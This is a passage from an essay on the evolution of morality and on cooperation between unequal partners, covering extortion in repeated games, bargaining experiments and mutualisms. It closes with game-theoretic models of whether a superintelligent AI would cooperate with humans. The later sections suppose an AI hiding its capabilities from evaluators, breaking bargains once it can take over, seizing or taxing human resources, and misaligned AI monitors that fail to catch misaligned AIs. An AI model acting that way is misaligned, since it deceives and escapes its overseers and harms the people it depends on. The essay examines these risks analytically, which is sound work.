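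Street rejects realism but still thinks things can matter, because she holds that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things. On this view, someone who cares about her children still has reason to look after them, but a coherent agent with quite different attitudes might have no reason to care about anybody's children.

Richard Joyce reaches a more sceptical conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo. If a man learns that his belief came from the pill, he should stop trusting it until he has other evidence, although it might still be true. Joyce thinks that natural selection gave people moral beliefs because the beliefs were useful, and that it would have done so even if there were no moral facts. He argues that people who learn this should suspend those beliefs unless they can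 support them independently.

The philosopher David Copp replies on the realist's behalf that evolution favoured moral responses that promote peace and cooperation. Any plausible theory of moral truth gives peace and cooperation a central place, he argues, so it is no great coincidence if our evolved responses roughly agree with the truth. A sceptic will object that Copp has assumed what morality is about before showing that people can know it. If Choi and Bowles are right that selection also favoured hostility to outsiders, Copp must then explain why only the peaceful responses match the truth.

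William FitzPatrick's answer seems better. He argues that people may reach many moral beliefs by reflection, as they do in mathematics. Nobody thinks that natural selection produced beliefs about advanced geometry, and it is doubtful that it produced the belief that foreigners have rights. His argument weakens the evolutionary challenge to moral beliefs but doesn't remove it, because reflection needs starting points, and Street would say that those evolved too.

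### Bostrom's sketch

In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), a draft set of numbered notes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats morality, law and custom as much the same sort of thing. In his account, norms develop by open or tacit agreement within a group, powerful people and coalitions have more say in them, and the norms include duties to punish violators by gossip or exclusion.

For Bostrom, a group's moral norms are the pattern its reactions would follow after slight idealisation, for instance once people had corrected plain mistakes of fact, so they can differ from what the group happens to condemn. The Utku forgave Briggs after a letter explained why she had lost her temper, and on his account that later response is the better guide to their norms. Moral claims can then be true or false, but their truth depends on the group.

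Bostrom sees the danger for the weak and asks whether his view comes too close to what the Athenians told the Melians. He answers that norms protecting the weak can arise, for example when part of an elite offers the wider population a deal to defeat its rivals, or when compassionate people use their influence. He also suggests that the meaning of "wrong" may be fixed by the norms of those who use the word. People in a society whose norm was "might makes right" might then speak truly in their own language when they called cruelty permissible, even though it would still be wrong in ours. Bostrom wonders what difference this makes, and it makes very little to the victims in that society.

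Families have norms and belong to societies with norms of their own. In the most speculative notes, Bostrom conjectures that this series may continue up to a "cosmic host", meaning whatever beings have the most influence over reality as a whole, which might be distant civilisations, superintelligences or gods. The strongest agent on one planet might then have reason to restrain itself in case something stronger cares how it behaves, just as an employee has reason to consider what the senior manager wants even if only the junior manager can dismiss him. Bostrom guesses that the highest norms favour cooperation, humility and some kindness to lesser beings, and he suggests building AI that wants to comply with them.

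This argument resembles the Melians' warning that Athens might one day need mercy, and has the same weakness, since a confident agent may accept the risk. Bostrom has no evidence that a cosmic host exists, and offers his account of its wishes as a guess. If such a host liked cruelty, its power would give weaker beings a motive to be cruel but would hardly make cruelty right.

### Care that outlasts its advantage

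Even if kindness evolved because it was advantageous, it does not follow that people are kind only when it is advantageous. Hamilton's rule explains why parents came to love their children, but a mother who learns that her son can never have children does not love him less. Selection favoured the love because of its average effects in the past, and she does not consider those effects before she feels it.

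Baumard and colleagues describe two possible partners, Bob and Ann, who have both been reliable so far. Bob respects other people's interests when this benefits him, while Ann respects them because she thinks they matter. Anyone who could tell the two apart would choose Ann, because Bob will cheat when he thinks it is safe. Trivers made a similar point in 1971, and people seem to look for this difference in motive. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, participants judged a hospital administrator who could either save a boy's life or save the hospital $1 million. They were outraged if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy.

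Bob could try to hide what he is like, but he might be discovered, which was Hobbes's answer to the Foole. If he would lose 50 times as much from discovery as he gains by cheating, he does worse than Ann once he wrongly thinks he is safe more than one time in 50. Baumard and colleagues add that working out the odds every time is a burden. They argue that human ancestors were bad enough at it that real concern about fairness was a more efficient way to get a good reputation.

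Ann's concern for others persists when the odds change. If she became so strong that nobody could exclude her, she might still treat people well, while Bob would have no reason to. The mutual-advantage account can therefore explain how someone comes to have a motive that no longer depends on advantage. But it gives Bob no reason to become like Ann, and if Ann's care evolved in the way Choi and Bowles describe, it may not extend beyond her group. Over many generations, selection could also weaken a disposition that was no longer advantageous.

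Ann has this concern because her ancestors needed partners, were poor at hiding their motives and often misjudged their chances of getting away with something. An agent that had never needed anyone, or that could calculate quickly and hide its motives well, would not have faced the same pressure. We could not expect it to share Ann's concern just because it understood why humans have it.

It might acquire something similar in another way. One possible process is what Bostrom calls "intrinsification", in which an agent first pursues something because it reliably leads to reward and ends up valuing it for its own sake. A machine rewarded for helping people might come to care about the people, or it might come to care about the reward or about appearing helpful. Its makers could not tell which by watching it behave well while good behaviour was to its advantage, because Bob behaves well then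 too.

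## Reciprocity when one side is much stronger

Self-interest may keep a man like Bob honest among rough equals, but many partnerships are very unequal. Even when neither partner is stronger, one can end up with a much smaller share because the other refuses to adapt.

### Imposing an unequal share

The folk theorem shows that two players can sustain a lopsided arrangement if both settle on it. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can impose such an arrangement without the other's agreement. They used the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments (5, 3, 1 and 0), the same payoffs as in the example of the two hunters who swap closed bags.

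Suppose the first hunter wants to gain three times as much from the swaps as the second. She looks only at the last swap and fills her bag with these probabilities:

| Last swap | Chance that she fills her bag |
|---|---|
| Both filled their bags | 11/13 |
| Only she filled hers | 1/2 |
| Only he filled his | 7/26 |
| Neither did | 0 |

Either hunter can be sure of averaging at least 1. If she follows this rule over a long series, her average will exceed 1 by three times as much as his does, however he plays. Press and Dyson call this multiple the extortion factor.

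Their figures are easy to check for a partner who always fills his bag. Let *a* be the share of swaps in which she fills hers. Then

*a* = (11/13)*a* + (7/26)(1 − *a*),

which gives *a* = 7/11. He earns 3 in those swaps and nothing in the others, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. She earns 3 in those swaps and 5 in the others, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. She therefore gains 2.73 over the minimum and he gains 0.91.

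| How often he fills his bag | His average | Her average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

He does best by always filling his bag, which also benefits her most. A partner who tries small changes and keeps whatever raises his own score will probably end up doing this. Press and Dyson did not prove this in general, but it happened in every simulation they ran.

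She can't take everything, though. As the extortion factor rises, the most he can earn falls towards 1, and he then has no reason to fill his bag.

The hunters in this example have the same moves and the same payoffs. The extorter gets more only because she holds to her rule while the other hunter adjusts to it. If he understands what she is doing, he can refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms, which hurts them both. Press and Dyson point out that this works only if she is paying attention. If she has fixed her rule and "gone to lunch", he gains nothing by resisting.

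### When extorters meet

Extortion does badly once it becomes common. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) observe in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that two extorters each get only the payoff for mutual defection. If extortion succeeds, it spreads, and extorters meet each other more often. In simulations, selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer, where outscoring others matters more than scoring well. In larger populations, extorters helped break up groups of defectors, and the win-stay, lose-shift strategy then replaced the extorters.

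The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin entered an extortion strategy in a new tournament like Axelrod's. Dyson remarks in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of his paper, that the strategy won many matches but scored poorly overall. Tit for tat had won few matches but scored well overall.

None of this protects the weaker side if extorters never have to deal with one another. Hilbe and colleagues also simulated hosts and the microbes living in them as two separate populations. When the microbes evolved faster than the hosts, they did well at first because they adapted quickly. In the long run, the slower hosts became extorters, and microbes that cooperated did better than those that didn't. In one set of simulations, the hosts ended with more than 90 per cent of the gains. The model might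 also fit buyers and sellers, or rulers and subjects, if one group is slower to change its behaviour.

### People who refuse

People do not always accept the terms that would earn them the most. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 German students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them their opponent was a program. Half of the students played against an extortionate program, and the rest against a generous one that was not designed to earn more than its partner.

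Every student would have earned the most by cooperating in every round. The students cooperated in 68 per cent of rounds with the generous programs but only 34 per cent with the extortionate ones. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. A student who cooperated 10 per cent less with the harsher extortionate program gave up about 1.1 cents a round, while the program lost about 2.9 cents. Refusing to cooperate therefore worked like the fines in Fehr and Gächter's experiments.

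The students may have been trying to teach another person a lesson. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students in China and varied two things: whether students knew they were playing a computer, and whether they played 60 rounds or 500. Students who knew and played 500 rounds gave in, cooperating with the extorter 76 per cent of the time in the last 100 rounds. The extorter's payoff averaged 2.94 a round over the whole game, compared with 2.26 for the generous program. Extortion did no better than generosity in the other three versions, including the one where students played 500 rounds without knowing. Resistance to extortion seems to depend partly on believing that there is someone to punish or persuade.

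D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort one another but succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of an equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. In other games, their attempts ended cooperation.

### Rich and poor contributors

The players in these games could help or harm one another equally. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies repeated public goods games in which some players can help or harm the others more. In each round, every player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to contribute. The experimenter multiplies each contribution by that player's productivity, and all the players share the total equally.

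A player who stops contributing saves (1 − *r*/*n*)*e* in every round from now on, because *r*/*n* of each token would have come back to her. The harshest response open to the others is to stop contributing for good, which deprives her of her share of their contributions from the next round onwards. Hauser and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium only if this threat is enough for everybody. If δ is the chance of another round, every player *i* with an endowment must satisfy

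δ × (1/*n*) × (sum of *r* × *e* for all the other players) ≥ (1 − *rᵢ*/*n*)*eᵢ*.

Suppose two players both have a productivity of 1.6, and one receives 75 tokens a round while the other receives 25. The rich player saves 15 a round by giving nothing and loses 20 a round once the poor player retaliates, so δ must be at least 0.75. If he had 80 of the 100 tokens, he would save 16 and lose 16. If he had 90, he would save 18 and lose only 8, because the poor player would have too little to withhold, and no prospect of future rounds could make contributing worthwhile for him.

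Productivity changes the result. Hauser and colleagues tested five combinations in an online experiment with 203 pairs. The last column of the table applies their condition to each combination.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Total if both give everything | δ must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 160 | 0.25 |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 160 | 0.75 |
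| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 160 | 0.37 |
| More productive player richer | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 175 | 0.23 |
| More productive player poorer | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 145 | no value below 1 is enough |

A very productive player gets back most of what she contributes, so she has little to gain by keeping it. Giving her more tokens also gives her more to withhold from the less productive player, who is more tempted to cheat. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, cooperation is easiest to sustain when the more productive player has about 69 of the 100 tokens. More than about 93 is too many, because the other player's contributions are then worth less to her than what she gains by keeping her own tokens.

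The pairs in the experiment behaved much as the model predicts. They produced the largest gains when the more productive player was richer, and most rich players in those pairs gave the same proportion of their tokens as their partners did. When the more productive player was poorer, the rich player often gave only as many tokens as the poorer player did, and contributions were much lower.

Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, confirmed this result in person, as part of a set of experiments with more than 1,600 participants. But in games where the group received a fixed reward only if contributions reached a threshold, they found that unequal endowments reduced the total payoff regardless of which player was richer. Players could reach the threshold in many ways, and a rich player might think it fair for everyone to give the same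 amount, while a poor one might think it fair for everyone to give the same proportion of their endowment. According to *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, experiments usually find that unequal endowments reduce cooperation and that the rich often give a smaller proportion than the poor.

Inequality therefore helps, but only in a narrow range of cases. Like the donation game, these games leave out force, since a rich player cannot seize anyone else's tokens.

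### Offers, gifts and taking

Two games help separate what people give because they have to from what they would give anyway. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. In a dictator game, the second player can't refuse.

In ultimatum games, proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average and responders refused about 16 per cent of offers, according to a 2004 meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games, where the recipient cannot refuse, reports an average gift of about 28 per cent, with more than a third of dictators giving nothing. The weaker player therefore seems to gain about 12 per cent of the money from being able to refuse. This comparison is rough because the averages come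 from different experiments, but it suggests that most of an ordinary offer does not depend on the threat of refusal.

The gifts are weaker evidence of generosity than they look, because a dictator in the usual game can only give or keep. In 2007 the economist John List gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5 to divide. About 71 per cent of dictators gave something. When other dictators could also take up to $5 from their partners, only about one in ten gave anything, and dictators took roughly $2.50 on average. When both players had earned their money by working, most dictators neither gave nor took. Some of what looks like generosity in dictator games is probably reluctance to make the meanest choice available. People also seem reluctant to take what someone else has worked for, and that protects the weak more than small gifts do.

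Having a little leverage can be worse than having none. In 2008 Michel Handgraaf and colleagues varied how much damage a responder could do by refusing an offer. Proposers offered less as that damage shrank, as the mutual-advantage account would predict, but they offered more when responders had no power. The researchers found that complete powerlessness made proposers feel responsible for the other person, whereas a weak threat led them to treat the division as a bargain. The responders did not expect this and preferred to have some power, which was probably wise, because a proposer who felt no such responsibility would have given a powerless responder nothing.

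### When only one side can punish

Punishment enforced cooperation in Fehr and Gächter's experiments, where every player had the same power to punish. In 2010 Nikos Nikiforakis, Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace made some players' fines more effective than others'. Groups cooperated as well as they did when all fines were equally effective and had the same average strength. The stronger players contributed about as much as the weaker ones but punished more and earned more. The weaker players could still fine anyone who cheated.

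If only one side can punish, it can use that power for its own benefit. *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* describes an earlier experiment in which one player repeatedly demanded money from another and could punish a refusal. The stronger players punished more often and more severely as they gained experience, and most of the weaker ones paid. Purely selfish players would never have punished, so the weaker ones would have had no reason to pay. The anger that makes people punish free riders at their own expense may also make an extorter's threats believable.

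Exclusion can work the same way. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) had one student, the "double player", play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with two others at once. In some groups, a fourth student waited outside the game, earning nothing. Every ten rounds, the double player could replace one of the two with the waiting student.

Only one of 17 double players without this power became an extorter, compared with 13 of 29 who had it. The experimenters counted players as extorters if they cooperated noticeably less than their partners but still made it worthwhile for their partners to cooperate.

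| Groups with a replacement | Double player's earnings per interaction | Partners' earnings per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Double player extorted (13 groups) | 27.1 cents | 16.1 cents |
| Double player did not extort (16 groups) | 22.1 cents | 22.1 cents |

Most of the extorters' partners gave in. The few who resisted were soon out of the game, and someone was always waiting to replace them, so refusing no longer worked as a punishment. Boehm's foragers could join forces against a bully, but these students could not talk to one another.

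Sixteen of the 29 double players did not extort, even though extorters earned about 5 cents more per interaction. This counts against pure self-interest and in Ann's favor. But a partner could not choose whether he met an extorter.

### Beans and their bacteria

Mutualisms, which are relationships between species that benefit both, show what can happen over much longer periods and without any feeling of responsibility. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, reviews the biology and notes that partners protect a mutualism from cheats by choosing whom to associate with or by imposing sanctions. Either method requires the ability to withhold something the partner needs.

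Soybeans and other legumes house bacteria in small root swellings called nodules. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them. Converting nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to reproduce, so a strain that ate the food and supplied no nitrogen would seem to have an advantage.

In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues surrounded some soybean nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen that contained almost no nitrogen, so that normally productive bacteria could supply the plant with very little of it. These bacteria reproduced only about half as much as bacteria in ordinary air, apparently because the plant let less oxygen reach them. The plant doesn't have to recognise which bacteria are cheating, as long as it supplies less to nodules that produce less.

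The bacteria have leverage too, because the plant needs nitrogen. If a farmer adds nitrogen fertiliser, a legume needs the bacteria less and forms fewer nodules. Over years of fertilising, the bacteria may also become less helpful to the plant. In 2015 Dylan Weese and colleagues found that clover grew less well with bacteria from plots that researchers had fertilised for more than 20 years than with bacteria from unfertilised plots nearby.

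### Partners no longer needed

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. Most of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus, so the host largely controls them. They have lasted because almost every complex cell still depends on them.

*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animal guts, is an exception. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues searched the genome of a strain from a chinchilla and found no sign of a mitochondrion. Its relatives that live without oxygen do not need mitochondria for energy, but they keep shrunken remnants that help make the clusters of iron and sulphur some proteins require. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* had acquired genes from bacteria that let them make these clusters elsewhere in the cell. After that, a cell could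 survive losing its mitochondrion, even if the mitochondrion still worked as well as before.

Horses lost their place much faster. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could pull a plough as well in 1960 as in 1915, but farmers had tractors, and lorries and cars had replaced horses on the roads. Owners bred fewer animals and sent many to slaughter. The owners were like Hume's farmer after he buys a reaping machine and no longer needs his neighbour's help. But the neighbour owned his own land and could go on farming alone, while the horses depended on their owners for food and pasture and could do nothing to keep either when their work lost its value.

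Mohseni uses both cases to answer the objection that very unequal partnerships can last. In his view, they last when the stronger partner still needs what the weaker one provides, or when it controls the weaker one's reproduction and keeps it on its own terms. Horse numbers in the United States recovered somewhat after 1960, mainly because people enjoyed riding and keeping them.

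## Whether a superintelligent AI would have reason to cooperate with humans

A superintelligent AI might one day need people as little as American farmers came to need horses. Unlike horses, people can make offers, carry out threats and take their work to a rival. But these abilities would protect people only if the AI stood to gain from their offers or lose from their actions.

One hope is that AI agents will live in a society. If there are many of them, and each does better by working with the others than by fighting them, they might settle on shared moral rules and exclude any agent that broke them, much as human groups have done. People could belong to the same society. Several companies are building AI systems at once, so a world with many agents is plausible. But this hope does not extend to a single AI that becomes dominant before it has rivals, because it would belong to no group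 that could exclude it. Even many AIs might deal mostly with one another, and their rules could then leave people out, as Epicurus left out those who make no compact.

Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks people would have reason to trade with ants if they could communicate with them. She is answering a common objection, that a powerful AI would not trade with people because people do not trade with ants. Ants could clean pipes, find leaks inside walls or chase other insects off crops, and people can't force them to do this work. She guesses that a million ants would keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 worth of sugar a day, much less than a human cleaner charges. The obstacle is that people can't tell ants what to do or promise to pay them. An AI could talk to people, so it would not face this obstacle.

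Grace concedes that ants can do many things people cannot, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything people can. She expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while, and adds that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way. If ants understood that leaving a kitchen would save them from poison, both they and the householder would gain from a deal. But the ants would be leaving to avoid harm from the same people they were trading with. The deal would leave them better off than being poisoned, but perhaps worse off than if nobody had built the house.

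In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that agreements tend to hold when both sides benefit enough, or when neither can be sure of winning a fight. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each could destroy the other, but that peace is in danger if one finds a way to be sure of winning. An AI too weak to overpower people might accept a deal that benefits both sides, but they expect it to keep the deal only until it can take over. They compare such an AI to an invasive species, because companies are designing AI systems to do what people now do.

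None of this settles how useful or how dangerous people would have to be. Two game-theoretic models give more definite answers.

### From sanctions to payment in advance

The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks what would stop an AI that gives no weight to human welfare from robbing people. His AI wants zinc, which people own, and can either buy or steal it. He then removes people's defences one at a time.

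A government can still punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity or computing power. The AI gains more from theft than from trade if it goes unpunished, but less if the government punishes it, so it trades when it expects punishment. Suppose a theft does people 8 units of harm and punishing the AI takes 3 units of effort. The government will then punish it, so the threat is credible. If punishment took 12 units, a calculating government would let the theft go. Fehr and Gächter's students punished free riders even at a loss to themselves. Angry people might therefore make more credible threats than Thompson's calculating ones, provided their sanctions could still hurt the AI.

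Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong for any government but has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own territory. If it takes everything, people move some of their mining to a rival's territory. It could instead take less, which he calls skimming, and leave people enough to make staying worthwhile.

Let *S* be what the AI gets in the period when it takes everything, and *T* what it gets in each period by skimming. Let *s* be what it can still take in each later period once people have left. As before, δ is the weight it gives to a benefit one period ahead. Skimming for ever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good when

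*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ(*S* − *s*), which rearranges to

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left-hand side is the output the AI loses by driving people away, discounted for the delay, and the right-hand side is the extra amount it can take today.

In the third situation people have nowhere to go, because one AI dominates the others or they all collude. Thompson, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson's work on dictators, argues that even this monopolist has a reason to hold back. People who have lost everything have little reason to go on producing, so the AI soon has little left to take. It can do better by taking a regular tax that leaves people enough to keep working, even if it gives them nothing in return. The condition is the same as before, except that *s* now stands for what the AI can take from people who produce very little.

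Suppose the AI gets 6 (*T*) in every period if it taxes. If it takes everything, it gets 10 (*S*) today and 2 (*s*) in every later period. Taking everything therefore gains it an extra 4 today and loses it 4 in every later period, so it taxes if its discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it could keep backup copies of itself and would never have to die of old age. Some safety researchers have proposed designing AI systems to care only about the short term, to stop them seeking power. Thompson warns that this could instead make a powerful one more likely to grab everything. But even without such a design, Bengio and colleagues observe, an AI that expects its makers to replace it with a newer version may have to act quickly, even if its plan might fail.

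Thompson accepts that even the patient AI might enslave people, but expects it to feed and educate its slaves and give them medical care as far as this raised their output over time. He calls this a shield against gratuitous cruelty, but it would not protect people from cruelty that made them work harder, and it would give the AI no reason to look after those too old or ill to work.

Patience also stops protecting people if the AI can replace them. Suppose that after seizing the mines it could run them with machines and earn 7 a period. Then *s* is 7 instead of 2, and the condition becomes 3δ ≥ 4, which is impossible when δ is below 1. The table compares the AI's totals in the two cases.

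| δ | Taxing people | Taking everything, then getting 2 a period from people | Taking everything, then getting 7 a period from machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 11.75 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 28 | 73 |

In the last column, a more patient AI would gain more by getting rid of the people, because it gives more weight to what the machines will produce later. Thompson's model excludes this case by assuming that *T* is larger than *s*.

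Thompson last considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. This AI has no future tax revenue to protect. But it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet, and people who expect to lose any surplus will mine only what they need for themselves. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance and wait. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's work on bandits and traders in west central Africa before colonial rule.

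Suppose the extra zinc would be worth 5 to the AI if it arrived at once, and the AI could get 3 by ignoring people and doing something else. The AI pays in advance if it values a benefit after the wait at least 0.6 times as much as the same benefit now. If it is less patient, it ignores people, who go on living at subsistence level.

Humans can credibly threaten to produce little, because producing more would only give the AI more to steal. But the threat depends on the AI being unable to force people to work. Most slave owners have forced people to work without paying them in advance, and an AI strong enough to enslave people, as Thompson imagines elsewhere, could presumably do the same.

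Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot escape it, and it is impatient. This list is incomplete, because all of his protections also depend on people continuing to produce something that the AI wants and cannot get with fewer resources without them.

### What people would have to contribute

Mohseni's model centres on that dependence. In the model, resources such as land, energy and materials total one unit. People get a share *x*, and the AI uses the rest for a goal of its own. The AI's capability, κ, is how much of that goal it achieves with one unit of resources when it is fully productive.

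The AI is fully productive only if people get at least a minimum share, x̄, which keeps their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Below that share, its productivity falls to a fraction θ of the full level. θ therefore measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can do nothing without people to 1 if it does just as well without them.

Mohseni compares the outcome with people's welfare before AI, when they had all the resources. He calls the share that restores that welfare *x_h*. It can be well below 1, because AI may help people get more out of what they have. In the formula he uses for his calculations, a share *x* gives people welfare of

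1 − e^(−*ax*),

where *a* is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, *a* and *x* are both 1, so people's welfare, *b_H*, is about 0.632. If AI makes their resources four times as productive, a quarter of the resources is enough to bring them back to 0.632, and *x_h* is 0.25.

Now suppose that the AI does not care about people at all. If it works with them and gives them *x*, it achieves κ(1 − *x*). Without them, it achieves κθ. Working with them is better for it only if

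κ(1 − *x*) > κθ.

Dividing by κ shows that *x* must be below 1 − θ. People need more than *x_h* to be better off than before AI, and at least x̄ to keep contributing. So both sides can gain only if

1 − θ > max(x̄, *x_h*).

If *x_h* is 0.25 and x̄ is 0.05, both sides can gain as long as θ is below 0.75. When θ is 0.5, any share between 0.25 and 0.5 would leave both better off. When θ is 0.9, the AI will give people less than a tenth of the resources, which leaves them with welfare below 0.33, about half of what they had before.

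Capability does not appear in the final condition. If an AI becomes a hundred times as capable but would still lose the same share of its output without people, it also gains a hundred times as much from their help. So a very capable AI that could not build its own chips might treat people well out of self-interest, while a less capable AI that did not need human help might not.

Even when both sides could gain, the AI may be able to claim almost all of the gain. In the extreme case, people get only what keeps them working or what they would have if bargaining failed, whichever is better. If failed bargaining would leave people with half their former welfare, a sufficiently strong AI can hold their welfare to about 0.316, even if it depends on them completely.

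Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In about 62 per cent of them, there was a share that would benefit both sides. An AI that did not care about people agreed to such a share in about 37 per cent. He points out that these figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

People could also have leverage by threatening to do damage. Let γ be the loss they could inflict if bargaining failed, as a proportion of what the AI could achieve with all the resources at full productivity. With the same figures as before, the AI will accept a share that leaves people better off than before AI only if

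1 − θ + γ > *x_h*.

The threat of damage can make a fully independent AI cooperate only if γ, the share of its potential output that people could destroy, exceeds 0.25. Suppose people could destroy 3 units. If the AI could produce 10 units (κ = 10), that is 30 per cent, and the threat is enough. If κ is 100, it is only 3 per cent, and people would have to be able to do more than eight times as much damage. Mohseni doesn't count such an arrangement as mutual benefit, because an AI that cooperates only to avoid damage would prefer a world without people.

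People who control something the AI needs may also have very different interests from the rest of humanity. If several groups can each supply the same thing, the AI can deal with whichever asks for the least, and each group ends up with no more than it would get without an agreement. Mohseni considers a case in which 5 per cent of the population controls the supply of computing power. Even if the AI doesn't care about them, this elite stays better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92. Everyone else already depends heavily on the AI's care when θ is 0.5. The gap arises because he gives the elite more bargaining power and less to lose from conflict, but these assumptions are reasonable for people who control what the AI cannot get elsewhere.

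### How much an AI would have to care

Once the AI is fully independent and people can't hurt it, people can be better off than before only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni represents this care by a number α between 0 and 1, which he calls alignment. The AI gives weight α to human welfare and 1 − α to its own goal.

If it gives people a share *x*, it loses κ*x* of its own output and they gain welfare *u*. It has a reason to do this only if

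α*u* > (1 − α)κ*x*.

People get less benefit from each further unit of resources, so any share above *x_h* gives them less welfare per unit than *x_h* does. An AI unwilling to give them *x_h* therefore won't give them more. Putting *x_h* and *b_H* into the condition and solving for α shows that α must be at least

κ*x_h*/(κ*x_h* + *b_H*).

With *x_h* at 0.25 and *b_H* at 0.632, this is about 0.80 when κ is 10, 0.975 when κ is 100 and 0.997 when κ is 1,000. An AI with a κ of 100 must give up 25 units of its own output to provide 0.632 units of human welfare. It will do so only if a unit of human welfare matters to it at least about 40 times as much as a unit of its own output.

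The value of α depends on the units used for output and welfare, so an α of 0.975 does not mean that an AI shares 97.5 per cent of human values. Mohseni relies only on the trend, which is the same in any units. The trend also depends on the AI having what he calls insatiable goals, meaning that as the AI becomes more capable, another unit of resources keeps becoming more valuable to it, compared with what the same unit does for people at the share *x_h*.

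The AI might also care about something that only tends to accompany human welfare, such as people's approval. Suppose its α is 0.98, just above the 0.975 it needs when κ is 100, but what people receive affects this proxy only half as strongly as it affects their welfare. By Mohseni's formula, the AI then behaves as if its α were about 0.96, and people end up worse off than they were before AI.

### Promises to a weaker party

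Bengio and colleagues fear that an AI would abandon its bargain with humans once it could take over, but people might anticipate this. In a two-period version of Mohseni's model, people can stop the development of a stronger AI after the first period. They do so if they expect the stronger AI to leave them with less than they have now, even when both sides could have gained by continuing. Hume's farmers similarly lost their harvests because they didn't trust each other to return help.

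A promise that the AI could not break would solve the problem, but people would have to enforce it against an agent much stronger than themselves, which might get around any mechanism they built. Mohseni therefore recommends making such commitments early, while people still have leverage. His model also assumes that people can act together to stop development. Bengio and colleagues describe companies and governments racing to build stronger systems, and any one company or government might continue after the others stopped.

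To stop development in time, people must also know how capable the AI is, and a capable AI has a reason to hide its ability. Suppose that it values continued development at 10, that people would stop it if they knew it was highly capable, and that an evaluation would detect the deception 40 per cent of the time. Hiding then brings it an expected benefit of 6, so it hides whenever that benefit outweighs the effort. An AI that cared about people would do the same if it valued continuing as much. In this model, people who catch an AI hiding its ability therefore learn that it is capable, but not that it is hostile. Mohseni cites experiments in which researchers got language models to underperform deliberately on tests of their abilities. These show that such concealment is possible, but not that a capable AI would choose it for this reason.

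### Exclusion among AIs

If AI systems had to punish those among them that mistreated people, people might not need leverage of their own. In Vanderschraaf's model, this kind of punishment protects the vulnerable. Mohseni asks how strong the punishment would have to be.

He imagines a population of AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share *x_a* of its resources to people and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction σ of its resources. On average it loses σ*q*, while an aligned variant gives up *x_a*. Misaligned variants therefore spread if

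σ*q* < *x_a*.

Suppose aligned variants leave a quarter of their resources to people, and monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 60 per cent of what they have. Misaligned variants then lose 30 per cent on average, more than the 25 per cent that aligned variants give up, so the misaligned variants die out. If the monitors catch only 40 per cent of them, the average loss falls to 24 per cent and the misaligned variants take over.

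Enforcement is more fragile if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors detect nothing, so detection falls from its initial level, *q₀*, to *q₀*(1 − *z*) when a proportion *z* of the population is misaligned. The penalty equals the gift when

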